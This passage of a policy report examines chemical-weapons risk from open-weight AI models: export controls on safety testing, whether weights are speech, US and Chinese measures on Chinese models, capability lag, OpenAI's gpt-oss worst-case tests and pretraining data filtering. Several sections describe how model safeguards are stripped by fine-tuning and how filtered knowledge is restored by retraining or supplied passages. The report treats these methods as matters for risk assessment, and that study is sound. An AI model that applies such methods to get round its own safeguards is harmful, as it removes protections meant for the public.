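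A licence can take a month or more, while developers often want to finish testing in a few weeks. They can wait, use only American testers, or go ahead without a licence and risk penalties. The paper warns that companies will choose smaller or weaker tests. Testers could also fear that getting a model to describe part of a weapons project would break the rule on services, although Bloomfield and colleagues think good-faith testing should not count as a violation.

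The problem is smaller under the Commerce regulations than under ITAR. Exporters can send certain biological information without a licence to the 43 mostly Western members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The Commerce and State Departments can also issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated exchanges with named people. But ITAR's special arrangements for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude information about biological agents.

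Bloomfield and colleagues make a careful legal argument but offer little evidence that export controls have harmed safety testing. They do not identify a test that a company cancelled or weakened because of the controls. Their main practical evidence is an October 2025 submission in which OpenAI, which would benefit from looser rules, listed export controls among the obstacles to safety testing. Foreign testers take part in at least some evaluations. In a statement mainly about hacking, Anthropic says that Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before release, but it doesn't say whether that work included chemistry.

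Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the controls, pointing out that companies have a reason to test a public model if they are responsible for what it reveals. They propose guidance stating that genuine safety tests are lawful, faster licensing, and a narrow exemption for approved organisations that screen their staff and keep records. They want the same arrangements for chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, because companies usually run these alongside the biological ones.

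This improvement would require few resources and would help with both hosted and open-weight models before release. After release, open-weight models are easier to test because a British chemist can download and examine them without receiving anything confidential from the American developer. The chemist's own questions and findings could still be sensitive, and sharing them might require permission under British law.

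### Are weights a form of speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means requiring permission before someone speaks. If publishing weights is speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint, and the government would need a very strong justification. The government has much more freedom to restrict publication if weights are more like a machine. The Supreme Court has not decided whether publishing weights is speech, and the closest cases are about encryption programs and files for making guns.

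In the 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him, two to one. It held that source code, the text in which programmers write software, was speech, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion with too few safeguards. The court then withdrew the decision and agreed to rehear the case. The government relaxed its controls on published encryption code before the court ruled again, so Bernstein's victory never became binding precedent.

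Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code had constitutional protection, but it did not decide whether the export controls were lawful. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a trial court upheld the government's decision to allow the export of a printed book about encryption but require a licence for a disk containing the same code.

The gun cases concern files closer to machinery. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group, posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department told the group to remove them, and copies stayed available elsewhere. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the restriction while the group's lawsuit continued. It found that the possible harm to national security outweighed the group's temporary loss, and it did not decide whether the files were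 speech.

The government settled with the group in 2018, but several states sued to stop the release. When responsibility for most guns moved to Commerce in 2020, the department kept a licence requirement for posting certain files ready to load into a printer or machine tool, even when anyone can download them. This requirement is probably the closest American model for licensing published weights. It also shows the practical weakness of such a rule, because it did nothing about the copies from 2013.

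Weights differ from both source code and gun files. Programmers write source code and can read it to learn how a method works, while nobody can learn much by reading 27 billion numbers. That makes weights look more like a machine part. But researchers publish weights to share results, others study and build on them, and a language model's main function is to produce text. A language model also has thousands of purposes, while a gun file has one.

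A court might treat model weights as speech and still allow limits on publishing them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that computer code was speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked films on DVD, because the ban targeted what the program did. That approach makes a restriction easier to defend, since the government has to show only that it serves an important interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. A licence requirement for models that tests show can help with chemical weapons might meet this standard, but a ban on publishing any capable model probably would not.

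*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, and argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. The government could then regulate weights without first winning the argument over whether they are speech. If a court later decided that they were, the licensing system would have a better chance of surviving.

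The usual model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court decision on film censorship. It requires a censor to decide within a short, fixed time and to go to court to ban a film. The court must rule promptly, and the censor has to prove its case. The order to Anthropic had none of these features. It took effect at once, gave few reasons and set no date for review. However, it concerned a commercial service, not the publication of weights.

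Someone who regards weights as machinery could object that this concedes too much, because governments license dangerous machines without having to go to court each time, and developers would use the extra steps to delay every refusal. Chemical-weapons tests also raise a practical difficulty, because the best evidence that a model is dangerous may be an answer that nobody should read out in open court. Judges handle secret evidence in other national-security cases, so this is probably manageable, but it would make a quick decision harder.

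Supporters of open models could object to even a fast and fair licensing process. A large company can wait a few weeks for a decision, but a hobbyist who has altered a model may give up. Officials also could not meet short deadlines for all of the roughly 2,500 new models on Hugging Face each day. A threshold as high as the Diffusion Rule's would reduce applications to a manageable number, but it would also exempt nearly every uncensored derivative unless the rule counted the computing used to train the original model.

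Congress took a narrower approach to weapons instructions in a 1999 law. The law makes it a federal crime to distribute information about making a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that someone use the information in a violent federal crime, or to give the information to someone while knowing they plan such a crime. Because the law punishes people afterwards and requires no permission in advance, it avoids the problem of prior restraint. It applies to a leaflet, a website or an answer copied from a chatbot. But prosecutors have to prove intent or knowledge, and someone who publishes a general-purpose model for millions of strangers will rarely have either.

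## Proposed United States measures against Chinese open-weight models

American controls on exporting weights do not restrict models that foreign companies publish, and in 2026 the best open-weight models came from China. From July, the United States government threatened to punish their developers, and it reportedly considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. It does not seem to have done either by early December, when private users could still download the weights. It had taken narrower steps, removing products made by the developer DeepSeek from federal systems and restricting the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

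### The dispute over Kimi K3

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June. The Beijing company Moonshot AI followed in July with a stronger model, Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that one independent index ranked K3 third in the world, although Moonshot said it trailed the most powerful proprietary models.

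American officials accused Moonshot of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, said Moonshot had built a platform to distill American models covertly and on a large scale. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration named Anthropic's Fable as the model copied but still defended open-weight models and ordinary distillation.

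Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 July that the United States could sanction the companies responsible, according to Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026). He soon also threatened to add them to the Commerce Department's Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to provide controlled goods and technology to foreign companies on this list. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the allegations on 27 July and threatened countermeasures, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026).

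There is reasonable evidence that copying took place, but less evidence that it explains K3's performance. In September Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its models that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot attributed K3's gains to changes in its architecture. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and had no obvious reason to defend a competitor, also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance, as Uren notes. Moonshot could have both used distillation and changed the architecture. This matters for policy because blocking distillation slows Chinese developers only to the extent that they depend on it.

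The dispute hardly involved chemistry. The officials complained about theft, and later also about data security and hacking. A version of K3 trained without copied answers would be just as useful to a poisoner, and so would an equally capable American model with published weights.

### What the proposals would require

Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a much broader measure in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have banned importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Congress did not pass the bill, which, read literally, could have made it a crime for a student to download a Qwen model for homework.

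The 2026 proposals targeted companies. An Entity List designation mainly limits what the listed company can buy, because the Commerce Department normally refuses the licences that its suppliers need, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Z.ai was already on the list when it released GLM-5.2, and American companies could still download and run the model. This casts doubt on Axios's claim that listing Chinese AI developers would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence. Designating Moonshot would make it harder for the company to get chips, but would not in itself require anyone to delete K3.

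Treasury sanctions go further, because they generally prohibit Americans from doing any business with the sanctioned party. According to Sharma, K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, which sanctions would presumably make impossible. Sanctions would be poorly suited to private users, who have a free file and no dealings with the company. The main sanctions statute also exempts "informational materials", which federal judges relied on in 2020 to block restrictions on the video app TikTok. It is unclear whether model weights qualify, and Sharma thinks a true ban on downloads might not be lawful.

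The host-liability proposal would affect open weights most directly. Sharma reported in September that the administration was considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. No text seems to be public, so it is unclear whether "hosting" would mean storing files, as Hugging Face does, or running a model for customers, as cloud companies do.

Both kinds of host matter more for K3 than for smaller models. K3 has more than two trillion weights, which would fill over 1,000 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each, compared with about 14 gigabytes for Qwen3.8-27B. Few people can run K3 at home, so most users would have to rent computers. A host-liability rule could make K3 much less convenient to use in the United States but have little effect on the 27-billion-weight models that already run on home computers.

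The table shows what each measure would mean in practice, including three described later. Several entries are inferences because the proposals do not specify the practical details.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Someone who already has a copy | Identifying a derivative | Detecting a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley's 2025 bill | Anyone importing Chinese AI into the United States | No clear duty, because the ban is on importing | Unclear whether an American alteration still counts as Chinese | Download records, if investigators could get them |
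| Entity List | Suppliers of the listed company | Need do nothing | Not needed, because the rule follows the company | Shipping and sales records |
| Treasury sanctions | Americans who deal with the developer | Probably need do nothing without payments or contracts | Licence terms might show a link to the developer | Bank records and contracts |
| Host liability | American hubs, cloud companies, or both | Might have to move it off a rented computer | Probably by the ancestry that uploaders declare | Complaints and searches of public pages |
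| DeepSeek orders | Federal agencies and their contractors | Must remove it from the systems covered | Suppliers must find out what their products use | Contractors' reports and network monitoring |
| Overseas computing rule | Data centres that serve Chinese companies | Need do nothing | Not needed | Customer and usage records |
| China's draft controls | Chinese exporters | Need do nothing | Unclear for altered versions | Registration, or the model appearing online |

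Only the DeepSeek orders clearly require anyone to remove a model they already have, and those orders apply to organisations that the government can question because it is their employer or customer. None of the measures would require a private person who has K3 on a disk to delete it.

Any rule that restricts a particular model is hard to apply to its derivatives. Anysphere, an American company, built the main model in its programming tool Cursor on a base from Moonshot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, and a user would not necessarily know this. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China spent seven months studying such uses at Anysphere, Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash through document requests and briefings. In the foreword to their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the two chairmen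 write that tracing derivatives is far harder than locating equipment. Document requests and briefings, which work on a company with lawyers and records, would not work on an anonymous account that renames a model and does not state which model it came from.

### What had taken effect by December

Sharma points out that, by September, Congress had restricted Chinese models only through government purchasing. The annual defence law of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a similar order for civilian agencies, under a 2018 law on the security of government suppliers.

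The DHS order covers DeepSeek's own products and third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Contractors whose contracts include the relevant clause must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors have supplied or used such a product, and report any they find within three business days. Agencies can ask for exceptions, for example when removal would affect a critical function, and the secretary must review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

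Most accounts date the order to 24 July, but the letter ordering the exclusion is dated 26 June, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. The public learned of it only in October. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders, but the civilian order covers more products than the other two, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). A derivative could therefore be forbidden in one department and allowed in another.

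Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). The department's main stated concern was that information would reach servers in China. This is a good reason to keep officials off DeepSeek's website but a weaker one for banning its weights, which agencies could run offline. CyberScoop notes that DeepSeek was the only Chinese developer named.

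The measure with the most visible effect is a Commerce Department rule restricting computing power, which took effect on 19 November. It covers overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing remotely to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already providing such services must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The rule applies at the training stage, and Washington can enforce it against companies that need American chips.

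Other proposals were still pending in early December:

- Senator Tom Cotton, in a July letter to the Commerce Secretary (Cotton (2026)), asked for the DeepSeek prohibitions to cover more Chinese models and all government contractors.
- The two House committees recommended in November that the government ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The second part would reach private companies.
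- The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would let the Commerce Department restrict an advanced model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Axios describes this as an emergency power that would cover a model's development, deployment and internal use.
- Three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment had won the approval they needed to go into the new defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

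The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a rule about chemical weapons, because it depends on what a model can do, regardless of where it was made. But a power to restrict deployment would come too late for a model whose weights were already public. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that any bill Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and that Democrats will then control both chambers. Hawley's 2025 bill will also lapse.

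### China's own draft controls

China began to consider limits on its side during the same months. On 16 October its Commerce and Science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters would need a licence for the weights and other core technology of a large model that met any one of three conditions:

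- training with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the American AI Diffusion Rule
- at least two trillion parameters, which roughly means weights
- a place in the world's top ten by performance, safety, amount of use or some other measure.

No Chinese model was known to have crossed the first threshold by October, and only four, including K3, had crossed the second. A developer could avoid the second by building a slightly smaller model. The third is vague enough to cover many models, because the draft does not say whose rankings count.

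The draft exempts weights that are already public, so it would not recall K3. Exports of open-source AI would also qualify for simpler procedures such as automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). If officials granted these licences to every developer, the rule would record releases but stop few of them. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to publishing weights.

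The public consultation closed on 15 November, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*. China does not seem to have issued a final version by early December, but developers had already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models. They say these changes came after the draft, but Alibaba also has a commercial reason to withhold the weights of its best model.

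The Chinese government, unlike the US government, can stop a Chinese developer from releasing a model. Its stated concerns are attacks on infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, so licensing officials might never ask about chemistry. Even if they did, small models that design molecules would probably fall below the thresholds.

### How much time a restriction buys

When one country restricts a model, it delays people elsewhere only until an equally capable unrestricted model appears. For example, if an American company keeps a powerful model closed and Chinese open-weight models are six months behind, anyone will be able to download something similar in about six months.

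Published estimates of that lag mostly fall between four and eight months. Epoch AI estimates about four. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, put GLM-5.2 about six months behind and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight. *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (Uren, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for leading open-weight models published in mid-April, depending on the measure. It also reports that a joint American and British evaluation put K3's hacking abilities roughly level with those of American models from six months earlier.

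The estimates differ partly because they cover different models, and DeepSeek V4 Pro may have been further behind than GLM-5.2. They also rely on different tests. K3 came third on a general index, but government testers found it well behind in hacking. Developers can prepare for public tests, so a model often looks closer to the frontier on those than on questions it has never seen. A lag measured against released products also leaves out models that American companies have finished but kept private.

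The House chairmen argue that the six-month assumption no longer holds for hacking. They cite an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The finding is serious, but it does not show that the lag has collapsed, because five months is within the British range for it.

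The case for banning a single Chinese model is weaker. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. CAISI's parent agency later identified Z.ai's model as the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. Even a perfect ban on K3 would therefore have delayed access to comparable hacking capabilities by about a month. A ban on all Chinese models would cause a longer delay, because the next supplier would have to be American or European, but only for people who could not get the files from abroad.

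Limits on computing power could also gain time by making releases less frequent. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months and expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to a source cited in The Business Times.

| | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lag just after a release | 6 months | 6 months |
| Lag just before the next one | 12 months | 18 months |
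| Average lag | 9 months | 12 months |

Doubling the interval between releases adds three months to the average lag and six to the longest. The increase would be larger if a lack of computing power also made each new model weaker, and smaller if Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai released a model in between.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but anonymous sources told Reuters that the new rule could push it into 2027. Reuters also attributed part of the delay to better defences against distillation. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs like one three or four times its size. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's technology industry, told VOA that the rule's effect would vary by developer, because Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than others do.

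None of the published estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones measures help with harmful chemistry. General tests may include ordinary chemistry questions, but a good exam result does not show whether a model could guide an untrained person through practical work. Any test of that ability needs secret questions and expert judges. Measuring the lag would also require American models with their safeguards off and a comparison with people who had only a textbook and a search engine. Hacking is easier to measure because a tester can run the attack on an isolated computer and see whether it works.

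The lag in chemistry could be shorter or longer than six months. It might not matter if the open-weight models of 2025 already give most of the help that a language model can give, because restricting newer models would then achieve little. If the dangerous ability has yet to appear, a six-month delay could be valuable if governments use it to tighten checks on suppliers or prepare hospitals.

### Restriction, common review or competition

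The House chairmen and Cotton want to act before Chinese models become too embedded to remove. The chairmen compare the models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American telephone carriers kept buying after Congress warned against it in 2012. Removing such equipment later required a programme of about $5 billion. The comparison is a good argument for rules on government purchasing, which are easiest to apply before an agency has built anything on a model. It has little bearing on poisoning, because those rules would not apply to a private person planning a crime.

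Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the government should ban models that fail a safety review, rather than judge them by country of origin. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), he criticises the administration for apparently excluding open-weight models from its voluntary safety reviews. He wants the same review for every model, open or hosted, foreign or American. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a related position in July, opposing a blanket ban but supporting stronger evaluations for models that could cause serious harm.

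Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so a common objection is that reviewing those safeguards is pointless. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from hosted models, for example by fine-tuning. This only partly answers the objection because a hosted model's provider can monitor the fine-tuning and stop it. A better reply might be that reviewers can test what an open-weight model does without its safeguards.

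MacCarthy also argues that a ban would work better than people expect, because users would need a hub such as Hugging Face or a cloud company to get or run the model, and American law can reach both. This is fairly convincing for K3, given its size, but much less so for a small language model or a molecule generator, which a person can download from a foreign site and run at home. He compares such a ban to gun control, but unlike a gun, a model file only has to be smuggled in once to supply everyone. He accepts that foreign hosts are the main gap and proposes cooperation with China to close it.

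Opponents of restriction warn that it would let China dominate the field, and more than 200 companies and organisations signed a letter against broad limits. Uren notes that American businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, capable and easy to run on their own machines. Sharma argues that developing countries adopt Chinese models for control and low prices, then come to depend on the Chinese chips, cloud services and future releases that go with them. She thinks an American ban would not change why these countries choose Chinese models, and that the United States needs to offer good open models and affordable computing of its own.

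Cotton and the House committees also want American open-weight models, so the two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. Supporting these models may well be the best policy for trade and influence, but it would give people attempting harmful chemistry another source of capable models that anyone can download and alter. A later ban on Chinese models would then delay misuse even less.

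## OpenAI's gpt-oss release and what can be done before weights are published

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models with about 117 billion and 21 billion weights. The smaller one runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the licence lets anyone alter and republish both. OpenAI had delayed the release in July for extra safety tests, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain the models to stop refusing harmful requests, and that the company could not then add safeguards or revoke access. OpenAI therefore had to estimate before release how much harm an altered copy could do.

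### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI tried to assess the absolute and marginal risks of gpt-oss. For absolute risk, it asked whether someone could turn gpt-oss into a model that reaches "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological threats than they could get without it. For marginal risk, OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss would help a misuser much more than existing open models would.

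The argument for judging a release by its marginal risk is that a determined misuser will use the best model available. If an equally good model is already on Hugging Face, withholding gpt-oss denies it to everyone else without stopping that person.

The weakness of this reasoning is that small gains add up. Suppose a score of 70 on some test marks a dangerous model, the best open model scores 40, and developers regard a gain of three points as insignificant. Ten releases, each three points better than the last, would reach 70, and every developer could truthfully say that its own model had added little. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on the tests, acknowledges this problem and advises developers to consider absolute risk too. An absolute limit would stop the tenth release, but only if every developer observed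 it. Once one had published a model above the limit, the others could again argue that theirs added little.

The models used for comparison also changed during OpenAI's testing. At first the company mainly compared gpt-oss with R1-0528, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, found that an altered gpt-oss generally did better. Then two more Chinese models came out, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss. Their release lowered the estimated marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss without making gpt-oss itself any safer.

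Özcan and colleagues criticise this approach as "a moving target" that depends on a company's internal rules and has no external oversight. OpenAI consulted outsiders, but they could not stop the release. The critics also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. European law now requires such tests for the most powerful models, but at the time each developer decided whether to run them.

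### OpenAI's worst-case study

Developers of open models had usually reported how often their model refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that this describes only the published version, which someone intent on misuse can change. Outside testers, including the Financial Times in May 2026, have quickly removed the safeguards of open models. Refusal rates are still prominent. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about an American open-weight model with 501 billion weights, says in its summary that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures are useful to a business that runs Beam unaltered, but they don't measure what an altered copy could do.

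OpenAI trained unreleased copies of the larger gpt-oss model to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in either biology or hacking. It assumed the attacker would be a skilled group that could gather specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI also tracks whether models can improve AI systems, but it did not train a copy to do this because gpt-oss was far from its threshold for that ability.

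The biology copy could search the web. OpenAI compared it with the three Chinese models and with a version of its own hosted model o3 that did not refuse. The table gives the results.

| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
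| Long questions about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, on average | About level | Three to five points better than R1-0528; the others not tested |

The comparison with o3 was mainly a way to judge absolute risk. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a model that did no better was presumably below High too. Wallace and colleagues report o3 a point behind on one test where the model card puts it first, but the two documents cover slightly different versions of gpt-oss. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach High.

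The comparison with open models is less reassuring because the altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest of them, though OpenAI described the difference as small. OpenAI had given only its own model extra training and web access, so the tests probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, which makes the conclusion about marginal risk more cautious than it first appears. Without the extra training or web access, gpt-oss had an open rival at or near its level on most tests.

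On hacking tasks, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and none completed a simulated attack on a network unaided. The extra training made little difference. Even without it, gpt-oss did not refuse the tasks, and most of its failures were not specific to hacking, such as stopping too early or using time poorly.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small, that they used simple tools, and that most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. They also suggest that an attacker might gain more by restoring material that OpenAI had removed from the original training text. A study like this can show that one well-funded attempt failed to produce a dangerous model, but it cannot rule out a better attempt later.

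### The outside reviewers

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the testing organisation METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. The company added training data on correcting laboratory procedures and created a new test from procedures not available online.

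OpenAI declined the other three urgent recommendations:

- Reviewers wanted all the tests to use a technique in which the model makes several attempts and keeps the best. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little gain from repeating the rest.
- They wanted OpenAI to stop using the test on published procedures in its thresholds, because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap.
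- They wanted an estimate of what someone could achieve by using a closed model and turning to an open one whenever it refused. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its harmless stand-in questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

The third recommendation is the most relevant to marginal risk. Someone planning a crime could use a hosted model for the innocent parts and an open one for the rest, so the open model might add more risk than its own scores suggest. OpenAI's reply is correct about its test questions, but it also shows that testing with harmless stand-ins reveals little about this kind of use.

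### Chemistry in the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI's framework has a single "Biological and Chemical" category, and the company concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in it. But all five tests listed under that heading are about biology, as are the four run with SecureBio. The altered model's training did include a public set of questions on hazardous chemistry and several sets on ordinary organic chemistry. Neither document reports a separate result for help with chemical weapons.

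The biology results are still some evidence about chemistry, because both fields require a model to recall technical facts, follow long procedures and find errors. But a model could be better at one than the other, and the practical obstacles differ. For example, the long questions about biological threats include a stage for growing the organism, which has no direct equivalent for a chemical.

Other developers have tested chemistry separately. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes tests that included 408 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry and 1,273 on biology. Experts also wrote questions about images of chemicals, with correct answers for the safe ones and rules for refusing the dangerous ones. According to the report, the model scored within the usual range for leading language models on tests of hazardous knowledge.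 Reflection AI's report also covers chemical and biological weapons in separate sections of its safety chapter.

Multiple-choice questions are a weak measure of how much practical help a model gives, since they mostly test whether it recognises a fact. But they do allow an altered model to be compared with its rivals in chemistry, a comparison that OpenAI's published results do not allow.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

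A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by removing the relevant documents before training. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, where a later user may be able to recover it. If the documents were removed, someone who disables the refusals gets a model that answers dangerous questions but contains little of the relevant knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on biology. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the text and the others on filtered versions.

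The filter worked in up to two stages. A program first searched each document for terms taken from 24,453 biology papers. It kept documents with fewer than two of these terms, which made up more than 90% of the total. In the two-stage version, a small language model then screened the rest for removal. The strictest version skipped this check and removed every document with two or more terms, or about one in 12.

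Filtering the training data in two stages used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, scoring about the same as guessing on one version of the test, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The team had excluded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, because always picking the longest answer on the original test scored 46%.

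O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, at least ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. This is a large improvement, but the attack used only about 0.06% as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two advanced chips. The researchers accept that an attacker could train for longer. They expect good data to be a bigger obstacle, because the public test and training material they used had cost more than $200,000 to create.

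The main weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use information someone gives it. The team wrote 1,000 questions and supplied each with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well because they had learned to read and reason about science, even though they lacked these facts. An additional safeguard reduced this ability, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with a supplied passage.

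The researchers note that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model. That is true when the passage is clear and complete. But someone with several technical papers might not understand them, and explaining them is the kind of help that governments worry about. Filtering therefore protects less when a model can search the web.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about current products. The models were small, could not hold a conversation and were weaker than other open models of their size. The team tested them with multiple-choice questions about biology and did not test chemistry.

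### Filtering in commercial models

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, reusing a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from its earlier model GPT-4o. It also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. To test whether this reduction worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. The two models performed about equally well in biology.

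*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a finding that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, but this does not really contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Halving the training data on a subject leaves a model plenty to learn from, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* filters were meant to remove all the relevant documents. OpenAI also compared two different models rather than two copies that differed only in their training data.

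Developers publish so little about their filters that it is hard to say more. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who helped write *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that companies are "incredibly secretive" about this. A regulator that wanted to require filtering would at least need to know how much text a company had removed and how it had checked the result.

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models trained with and without material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced the score on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which Anthropic describes as a reduction of a third. The absolute difference was only about three points, and even the unfiltered model knew little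 of the material.

The filtered model did no worse on ordinary tests, which is encouraging. But Chen and colleagues did not report results for chemical weapons separately from those for other weapons, and they did not test whether further training could restore the lost knowledge.

### Why chemistry may be harder to filter

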